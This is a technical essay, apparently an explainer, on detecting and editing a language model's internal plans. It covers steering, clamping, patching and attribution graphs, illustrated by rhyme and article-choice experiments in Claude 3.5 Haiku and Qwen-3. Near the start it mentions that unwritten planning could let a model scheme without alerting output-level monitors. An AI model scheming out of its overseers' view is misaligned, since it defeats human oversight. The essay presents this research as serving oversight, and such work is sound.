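# Intervening on a language model's internal plans instead of its outputs

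## What an internal plan is and how it can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It carries out a long computation for each token, and most of that computation leaves no trace in the text. Part of it can concern words further ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line of verse that ended with that word. A planning representation is an internal activation pattern that stands for later content and causes the model to produce it. A plan-level intervention changes that pattern during generation, before the model writes the planned content.

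Many safeguards are output-level checks, meaning filters or monitors that read only text the model has written, including its written reasoning. They cannot act until that text exists, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that unwritten planning could allow a model to scheme without alerting external monitors. If a model settles on later content before writing it, the network's architecture makes it possible, at least in principle, to change that content inside the network instead of filtering the text.

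### How earlier computation reaches later words

The models discussed here are transformers, and this description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

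Each layer has two parts. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes every position separately. The attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream of one token and adds to the residual stream of another. At position i, a head adds the vector

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads and how it writes it. The attention pattern A determines how much the head takes from each position, and in a text-generating model it covers only the current position and earlier ones.

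When a language model chooses the last word of a line of verse, its attention heads can still use a vector computed at the end of the previous line. Editing that vector doesn't change the text already written, but any later token that draws on the vector will use the edited version.

### Present in the network, but not necessarily in use

Elhage and colleagues also note that information a layer adds to the residual stream persists there unless another layer actively deletes it. Information can therefore remain in the stream without any later layer using it. The most common way to look for plans is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, such as a word the model will write later. A successful probe shows that the word can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

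Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning. They also cite work by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) in which probes decoded information that the model did not use. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* that the probe itself can also learn. A sufficiently capable probe that received only a representation of "grab it" might learn that "rabbit" is a likely rhyme, in which case its success would reflect its own learning rather than a plan in the model.

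Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compressed the hidden states of small GPT-style models into discrete codes and estimated the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for later text. On tasks that required looking further ahead, the states before the output held information about tokens beyond the next one. When the task was mostly local syntax, the dependence was concentrated near the next token. This is better evidence than a probe score, but mutual information is symmetric and doesn't show that one state caused the other. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see how the text changes.

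### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

To change one piece of content and little else, researchers need a unit that represents that content. Single neurons rarely work because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that tends to be active for one recognisable concept.

Researchers can obtain features with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's MLP layers using sparse features, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. In Hanna and Ameisen's notation, it computes feature activations z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) from the MLP's input h, then estimates the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is therefore the direction in which one feature contributes to that estimate. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely, and they sometimes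 mislabel it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5 when it was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so it left out a good deal of what the MLPs do.

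Once researchers have identified a model's features, they can draw an attribution graph, which maps how those features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The weight of an arrow is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. An 18-layer research model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph had two main routes to that answer. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other ran from Jordan's name through features for basketball.

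Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because it describes a stand-in. In it, transcoder features replace the MLPs, and error terms supply whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt. The error terms make the stand-in's outputs match the original's exactly, but the two networks may still reach the same answer by different means. The error terms have no inputs and no interpretation. The stand-in also copies its attention patterns from the original run, so the graph cannot explain why a head read from one position and not another. This can hide the interesting part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features marking the correct option but did not show how the model had recognised it as correct.

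Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the stand-in matches the original 18-layer model by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

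Researchers therefore need to test the graph by intervening on the original model. In the basketball case, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two groups act along parallel routes. The set-up of these experiments nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects on other features will match the graph, so such a match is weak evidence. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

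### Four ways of editing an activation

The standard edits change activations at chosen layers and token positions while the model runs, leaving its weights and the prompt unchanged. Lower layers and earlier positions stay the same because information flows only to higher layers and later positions, which the model normally recomputes from the altered values.

**Ablation** sets a feature to zero or removes a direction from the activations. If v is a direction of length one, the edit h ← h − (h·v)v removes the part of the residual stream h that points along v and keeps the rest. Researchers also ablate whole components, but this can disrupt several kinds of information at once. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about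 a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component damages whichever of these it encoded. They consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average value over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Even if ablating a component has no effect, the model may normally use it, because backup components sometimes compensate for its loss.

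**Steering** adds or subtracts a chosen direction:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. Suppose a toy model's stream has only two entries, the score for "awful" and the score for "lovely". With h = (3, 1), the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives "awful" a probability of 88 per cent. Let v = (−2, 2). At α = 0.5 the stream becomes (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the two words are equally likely. At α = 1 it becomes (1, 3), and "lovely" has a probability of 88 per cent.

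In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other at the same layer. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful" instead of the insult it produced unsteered. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings worked best when added at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of completions turned to weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

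Edits are less predictable in real networks than in the toy one. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state it is applied to and on the computation that follows, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the method's inconsistency. Editing plans also poses its own difficulty. Researchers often steer at every successive position to influence a whole response, so a word that appears late in the response may not result from what the edit did early on.

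**Clamping** fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. If the feature's ordinary activation is 4 and it writes along the direction d, then clamping it to 0 subtracts 4d from what it writes, clamping it to −4 subtracts 8d, and clamping it to 20 adds 16d. Ameisen and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered 36 + 59. When they flipped the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added the final 9 to itself. Flipping the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding the final 6 to itself would give 92. They advise against reading too much into the numbers.

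They also found that setting a feature to zero was often too weak, and that they had to use negative multiples of its value to change the output much. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. A transcoder feature never goes negative when the model runs normally, so a result that needs a strong negative clamp is weaker evidence about ordinary operation than one that appears at zero. Cross-layer features are harder to edit because they write to several layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the layers above respond. They also keep the attention patterns from the unedited run, so these experiments omit any effect of an edit on where the attention heads read from. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, also sets transcoder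 features to arbitrary values, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the release of such tools for open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The model completes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to transfer information about the landmark.

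The information a patch isolates depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the language of the prompt, not the landmark. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring either brings the behaviour back.

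### Goal, plan and output

Any of these edits can change a later word, but that change alone does not prove that the model planned much. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned content fits. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would show only forward planning, because "is" follows naturally whether or not the model already represents "Austin". A rhyming line of verse calls for backward planning as well, because the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it.

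In Lindsey and colleagues' couplet, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model's second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The goal is for the second line to rhyme, the plan is to end it on "rabbit", and the output is the line itself. Several plans could meet the same goal ("habit" would rhyme too), and the model could carry out each plan with many different lines. An output-level check can use only the finished words. Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" removes the plan but may leave the goal of rhyming in place, in which case the model can choose another rhyming word. Changing the representation of the rhyme sound changes the goal itself. Lindsey and colleagues tried both, suppressing and injecting rhyme sounds as well as planned words.

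## Changing the planned rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. A model could improvise, writing a plausible line one word at a time and looking for a word that meets both requirements only when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to work this way, with features for the rhyme sound and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

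### The path from "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues took the model's most likely token at each step, which gave the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has 30 million features, to draw an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit".

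Important parts of the circuit were on the newline token between the two lines, which the model processes before it writes the second line. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". Those activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, these word features on the newline increased the activity of other features that promote writing "rabbit", which the model then wrote.

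The full graph is more complicated. Some groups of features promoted parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One feature in a late layer lowered the score of "rabbit" just before the model wrote the word, while raising the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this kind regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

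### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

Lindsey and colleagues edited the original model's activations at the newline to test whether it worked as the graph described. They suppressed the planned words and the rhyme sound, injected other words and rhyme sounds, and measured the probability of each final word. The edits strongly affected those probabilities, as expected from the graph.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line on "habit", which also rhymes and makes sense. The "habit" features were already active on the newline before the edit. The researchers think that the model represents several candidate plans in parallel, each with its own features. Suppressing one candidate therefore makes the model more likely to use another, which is harmless in a poem but could be a problem if the suppressed plan were dangerous. Editing the rhyme sound acts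 one step earlier, on the features that support both "rabbit" and "habit".

The injected feature, for the word "green", came from a different poem, where it had played the same role as the "rabbit" feature here. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. With this feature added at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "green" that Anthropic describes as sensible but no longer rhyming.

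Injecting "green" is better evidence of control than suppressing "rabbit". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from writing "rabbit", including damage unrelated to planning. General damage is a much less plausible explanation for "green", which neither the original line nor the rhyme calls for.

### Moving the edit from token to token

Lindsey and colleagues next tested whether the location of the edit mattered. They combined negative steering on "rabbit" and "habit" with positive steering on "green", applied it at one token position at a time, and measured how likely the final word was to change. The edit worked only at the newline, which was also the only position where the planning features were active in the unedited model.

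The design of the test accounts for some of the sharp contrast between the newline and its neighbours. If the researchers suppressed features here in their usual way, by setting each one to a negative multiple of its original value, the suppression changed nothing at positions where that value was zero, and the result there depended only on the "green" injection.

The method keeps the attention patterns of the unedited run, so a change at a token could reach the last word only if some head was already reading from that token. Heads were already carrying information from the newline to the end of the line, so a change there could reach the last word. The test therefore shows that "green" had no effect at other positions through the routes the model was already using. If the attention patterns had been allowed to change in response to the edit, the heads might have picked up "green" from another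 position.

Lindsey and colleagues also do not state how strongly they steered in this test. The strength matters because Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, often inject a feature at well above its typical activation when it was not already active on the prompt. In another experiment in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms, so that the model would give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite. The change took effect at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times. A stronger injection of "green" might have worked at other positions too.

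The importance of the newline may also be specific to this model or this method. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the rhymes of open-weights models by steering at the last word of the first line.

### The words that lead up to the rhyme

By themselves, these experiments are evidence only of forward planning, because they concern the final word. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second attribution graph from the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features on the newline contributed to "like", and they promoted features that are active before comparisons, in phrases such as "like a". This makes sense given the planned ending, since a comparison lets a line about hunger end in "rabbit".

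Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this transition as well. Maar and colleagues give the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Hunger can be a habit, so the line no longer needs a comparison. Both versions start with "His hunger was" and first differ at the fourth word, well before the rhyme. If the model chose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, there would be no reason for an edit to the rhyme word to change the fourth word to suit the new ending.

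In the next experiment, Lindsey and colleagues repeated their earlier interventions but let the model write the whole second line from scratch. They drew 500 samples for each intervention to estimate how often the line ended in each word, which gives each estimate a 95 per cent margin of error of about four percentage points at most. The model restructured its lines to end in a word that matched the edit.

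This experiment is also closer to the model's normal operation than the earlier ones. When the model writes new words, there is no unedited run of the same text to copy attention patterns from, so the attention heads at those positions presumably computed their own patterns.

### Twenty-five other poems

The results above all come from one couplet, so Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test, injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that is 35 successes in 50 trials, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 56 to 81 per cent. The result is still far higher than one would expect without the edit, since neither word is a natural ending for most poems.

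They printed the results for four of the poems as examples of success:

| End of the first line | End of the original second line | End of the second line with "green" injected | End of the second line with "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gentle light" | "peaceful night" | "meadow's verdant green" | "path of a lone white rabbit" |
| "raindrops fall" | "enchanting us all" | "the world is wet and green" | "slow like a timid hare" |
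| "reader's delight" | "bibliophile's might" | "lined with stories, vibrant and green" | "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" |
| "bot named Claude" | "never flawed" | "tried to be helpful and green" | "loved to chat like a rabbit" |

None of the eight edited lines rhymes with its first line, whereas all four originals do. The first line was already fixed when the edit was made, so a second line ending in "green" could not rhyme with "light". In these examples the model ended the line with the injected word, and nothing later in the network restored the rhyme. However, the table contains only successes, and the model may have kept the rhyme in some of the other 30 per cent of cases.

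The edited lines are still grammatical, and most of them stay on the subject of the first line. For example, the rain leaves the world "wet and green", and the boxes of books become shelves of stories. The rhythm suffers in places. The line about pages that hop and bounce has 15 syllables, while the line before it has nine. The line about the bot that tried to be "helpful and green" makes the least sense, because it isn't clear what "green" means there.

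Some of these lines are better evidence of backward planning than others. Three of the four "green" lines end in "and green", which is an easy way to add the adjective to almost anything. The model could have written most of each line as usual and made room for "green" only near the end. Three of the four lines in the last column also use an easy method, "like a", since a comparison can bring an animal into a poem on any subject. "Hop and bounce" is stronger evidence because those words suit a rabbit, have little to do with books, and come before the word "rabbit".

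The line ending in "hare" suggests that the edited feature carries some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself. If the feature stood only for the word, we would expect the model to write "rabbit" or fail. It instead wrote a different word for a very similar animal, and prepared for it with "timid". However, the edit may also have raised the scores of words related to "rabbit", and "hare" may have scored highest. One line is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

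The "green" examples look more like edits to a word. All four lines use the same word, but its meaning shifts from the colour of a meadow to some unclear quality of the bot. The feature is active on "green" in many contexts, which fits this reading. It also responds to misspellings, but that shows only that it doesn't depend on one exact spelling. Some planning features may represent something closer to a word, and others something closer to a concept. If so, a researcher can't assume that an edit to one will behave like an edit to another.

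The "hare" line also makes the 70 per cent figure harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues describe the figure as the share of lines that ended with the injected word, yet they print this line among the successes. Either they also counted closely related words, or they used a looser standard for choosing examples than for counting. With so few trials, a handful of such lines would change the percentage noticeably.

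### What constrained patching can and cannot confirm

Lindsey and colleagues made their edits with constrained patching, a technique Ameisen and colleagues devised to deal with a problem specific to cross-layer features. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, some of what happens in layer 3 may already result from what happened in layer 2. If researchers added the feature's contribution at both layers while the model ran, layer 3 would receive part of the effect twice, once from the edit itself and once through layer 2. The excess could become large over many layers.

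Constrained patching avoids this by holding the edited MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, called the intervention layer, so only the layers above it respond to the edit.

Fixing the MLP outputs removes some real effects of the edit. Suppose the edited feature is in layer 1 and the intervention layer is layer 5. A feature in layer 3 may change because the edited feature writes directly to its input. That change would normally affect layers 4 and 5 too, but the MLP outputs there are already fixed, so at least some of those effects are overwritten. A higher intervention layer overwrites more of the model's own response, and at the top layer no MLP would be left to respond. A lower one leaves out part of what the edited feature writes. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one that gives the largest effect, so their results show what an edit can do under favourable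 conditions, and an arbitrary choice of layer would probably have a smaller effect.

The technique also affects which results count as evidence. In simplified form, the graph for the couplet describes a chain:

rhyme sound → planned word "rabbit" → features that promote writing "rabbit" → the word "rabbit"

If researchers suppress the rhyme sound, the activity of the planned-word features will almost certainly fall. The link between them in the graph is calculated from fixed weights and attention patterns, and the edit acts through the same weights and patterns. If the planned-word features read from a layer at or below the intervention layer, the edit's effect is guaranteed to agree with the graph.

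The later steps could fail because some mechanism missing from the graph overwhelms the predicted effect above the intervention layer, or because the indirect part of the chain does not exist in the original model. The model's output is a better test because nothing in the technique forces the last word to change from "rabbit" to "green", and anyone can see the change by reading the line. Lindsey and colleagues also settled their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of the edits, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

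The rewritten lines are therefore the strongest part of the evidence. They support the claim that the newline features influence both the last word and the words before it. They give weaker support for the detailed route shown in the graph, because several routes from the newline to the last word could produce the same line.

### How often the method finds a plan

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one. The count doesn't show which explanation applies, so the share of rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans could be higher than half if the CLT missed many plans.

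The 70 per cent success rate does not reflect this figure, because in the test on 25 poems the researchers injected two features they had already identified and did not need to find the model's own plan in each poem. Suppressing a plan requires finding it first, so on these numbers someone trying to remove the planned word from an arbitrary poem would have nothing to edit about half of the time, however well the edit itself worked.

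The carrot couplet was also not a typical prompt. It comes from the roughly one in four prompts for which the researchers found their graphs satisfying, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They present each case as an existence proof, evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They tried to pick each case before running its validation experiments, so they did not select the couplet because its interventions had worked. The random sample of 25 poems adds some evidence beyond this one case, although it tests injection and not the discovery of plans.

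Anthropic says that even a successful graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation on short, simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. A couplet is about as short and rigidly structured as a planning task can be, and its plan is a single word for which the CLT happened to have features. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that more complex plans could each correspond to one of a fixed set of features. They presume that features combine to represent such plans, but don't say how.

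Maar and colleagues point out that independent researchers cannot check the work directly, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, and that the evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from that one model. Repeating the study on an open model with the same tools would take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with five million features for a model of nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. That CLT would have a sixth as many features as the one used to find "rabbit".

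## Telling a plan from a push towards one word

Some of the edited couplets have a simpler explanation. Injecting "green" at the newline may just raise the score of "green" later in the line, so the model writes it as soon as an adjective fits. Developers can already raise or lower a chosen word's score at the output, so this kind of edit would be output control applied earlier. This could explain the couplet in which a bot "tried to be helpful and green", but not the one about hunger, where the words before the rhyme also changed.

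To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a definition of a plan that excludes a push towards one word, and enough examples to test it on. Hanna and Ameisen offer both, using Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open-weights models.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, a representation formed after the model has read n tokens causes it to write a particular token or concept, t, at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that t fits. A push towards one word could pass as forward planning, but it would not cause the model to write words that lead up to that word.

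The requirement for forward planning already rules out some apparent plans. Following an experiment by Dong and colleagues (2025), Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Ma and Rui (2026) report a similar result for couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. They could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in many models, but the rhyme information at that position drove the output only in Gemma-3-27B.

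### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test is a very small planning task in which the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and "an" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel sound. A model that has not yet selected a noun can only guess the article. In the terms above, "accountant" is t and "an" is the context that licenses it.

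They wrote 458 such prompts about professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an", and put one solved example before each to show the models the format. They then measured recall, the share of prompts calling for a given article on which the model wrote it. All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but a model can score 1 by always writing "a", as the two smallest did. Recall for "an" rose through the 4 and 8 billion parameter models and passed 0.8 only in the 14 billion parameter model.

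When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models often produced the intended noun, so an inability to produce the noun does not explain the smaller models' failures. The problem is clearer in a second task. When a prompt said that 4 of 5 dogs had left, small models wrote that there "are 1 dog". They got the number right but did not use it in time to choose the verb.

The attribution graphs for the 14B model suggest how the model succeeds. At the word "is", features for "accountant" are already active. They feed into features that promote an article, which raise the score of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen needed to find the planning features on every prompt automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the noun (or the start of it) or had the noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

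They then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article. This lowered the probability of the correct article only on prompts that called for "an". Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by 5. This sharply raised the probability of "an" where "an" was correct and barely changed it where "a" was correct. They attribute this to "a" being the default, so the plan matters mainly when the model has to choose "an" instead.

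Zeroing is better evidence of how the model normally works, but the multiplication also worked in the 4B and 8B models, and it helps explain why they fail. These models seem to have the connections from noun to article but fail partly because too little of the plan is active. They had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

### Ruling out a direct push

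Changing many features at once could affect the article just by disturbing the model, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated both edits on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at "is". Zeroing random features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them by 5 did not improve it. The improvement therefore depended on which features they multiplied.

A more serious possibility is that the "accountant" features push up "an" directly. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the end of the network, a feature with activation a that writes along direction d adds

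a (d · u)

to the score of a word whose output vector is u. If d happens to point partly towards the vector for "an", the feature will raise the score of "an" without any later step working out which article "accountant" needs. With a = 2 and d · u = 0.3, for example, the feature adds 0.6 to the score, and multiplying it by 5 brings that to 3. Together with some other mechanism that promotes both articles after "is", this could be enough to produce "an". The apparent plan would then be a push towards two words instead of one.

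To check, Hanna and Ameisen made the same edits while freezing all the model's other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them by 5 lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those for articles. Zeroing still did some harm, so a direct push may account for a small part of the effect.

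The direct part is larger in some tasks. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in the English phrase "three head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words and swapped the planning features between them. At best, the model switched to the expected measure word in 52 per cent of cases. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun promotes both. The frozen-feature test is therefore important for any claim that an edit has changed a plan, because without freezing, the results look much the same whether the edit changed a plan or only pushed the model towards one word.

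It is also possible that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in the task about dogs, where they are much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit.

When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features do not promote articles by themselves. The frozen-feature test therefore does not show that the features make a model prepare for the planned noun wherever they are active. The same features can be part of a plan in one text and act more like a push towards a word in another. In the original task, the sentence already called for an article, and the features only had to influence which one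 the model chose.

Researchers using other methods have found the same link between noun and article. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open-weights models towards a noun that needed the other article, intervening at the question mark of a question, and the article changed to match. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested three models with one to three billion parameters. They trained a probe on the activations from which the model predicts the article, and at the best layers the word that followed the article was among the probe's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. They then changed only the part of the model's forecast that represents whether that word starts with a vowel sound. At the best layer in each model, this flipped 84 to 90 per cent of the articles.

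Kim and Lee's edit is more precise than swapping one noun for another because it targets only the property of the noun that matters for the article. But it worked best in late layers, where the same direction might also affect the article's score directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their account relies on a probe and does not identify the computation behind the choice of article.

### Couplets that changed without preparing the rhyme

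An article is right next to its noun, so to look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model wrote an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and a rhyme that at least matched the vowel about 80 per cent.

The attribution graphs suggest that the model usually rhymed with little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the model's position in it become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active. The sound influences the next word only from that point. When Hanna and Ameisen strongly suppressed the features that mark the approach of a line's end, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the couplets they had originally rhymed.

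The rhyme features at the end of the first line are the best candidates for a plan, if there is one. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3, then added the features for another sound, taken from a different couplet, at 7 times their original strength. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40 per cent of the new lines ended in an exact rhyme for the new sound. This is good evidence of forward planning, given that the models do not rhyme very reliably even without the intervention.

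The test for backward planning checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. In Claude's couplet, for example, "His hunger was a powerful" leads easily to "habit", while "His hunger was like a starving" does not. A model that has prepared for "habit" should be more likely to end on that word after the first opening.

Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the words written under steering had not prepared for the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Without steering, the model finished the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so those lines still suited the old ending fairly well. It finished the original lines with the old rhyme nearly 100 per cent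 of the time, but Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that the model originally rhymed, which inflates that figure.

Steering did change the intermediate words. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a line written with ordinary random sampling did. But this change is not enough to show backward planning, because an edit can alter the intermediate words for many reasons, and the new words may suit the new ending no better than the old ones did.

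Using a different test, Maar and colleagues do find backward planning in couplets, including those written by Qwen-3 models. They removed the first line and the last word, then let the model fill in the last word without steering. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. This could partly reflect the subject of the poem, since a first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about light whether or not the model plans the rhyme. But they also steered models towards a different rhyme while keeping the first line unchanged, and the filled-in word matched the new rhyme at close to the usual rate.

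The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still use the original rhyme, and their steering may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Without the first line, even a small contribution from those words can be detected. The two teams also used different edits. Hanna and Ameisen changed individual rhyme features, which their search only partly captured, while Maar and colleagues added the average difference between two sets of activations. Together, the results suggest that Qwen-3 models prepare for a rhyme, but too little to have a measurable effect when the model is already being pushed towards that rhyme.

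### Short plans in stories

Some couplets gave a better hint of preparation. In the 14B model, a feature that promotes "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen thought the model might use such features to plan a short phrase rather than a line, so they amplified them to between 3 and 7 times their original strength in fragments from TinyStories, a set of simple stories.

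They asked whether the model wrote the target word, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to suit it. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat and followed it. With steering, she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". Their instructions to the model that judged coherence include a sample story in which "there was a day when all the day of day day day". The sample contains the target word but nothing that prepares for it, as one would expect from a crude push towards that word.

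Larger models adapted the context more often, but even the 14B model met all three requirements in only about 10 per cent of cases. Hanna and Ameisen say their uncertainty about these features is "rather high". They raise the possibility that the features promote familiar phrases ending in the target word, which would be only slightly more than a push towards one word.

### A definition based on removing the plan

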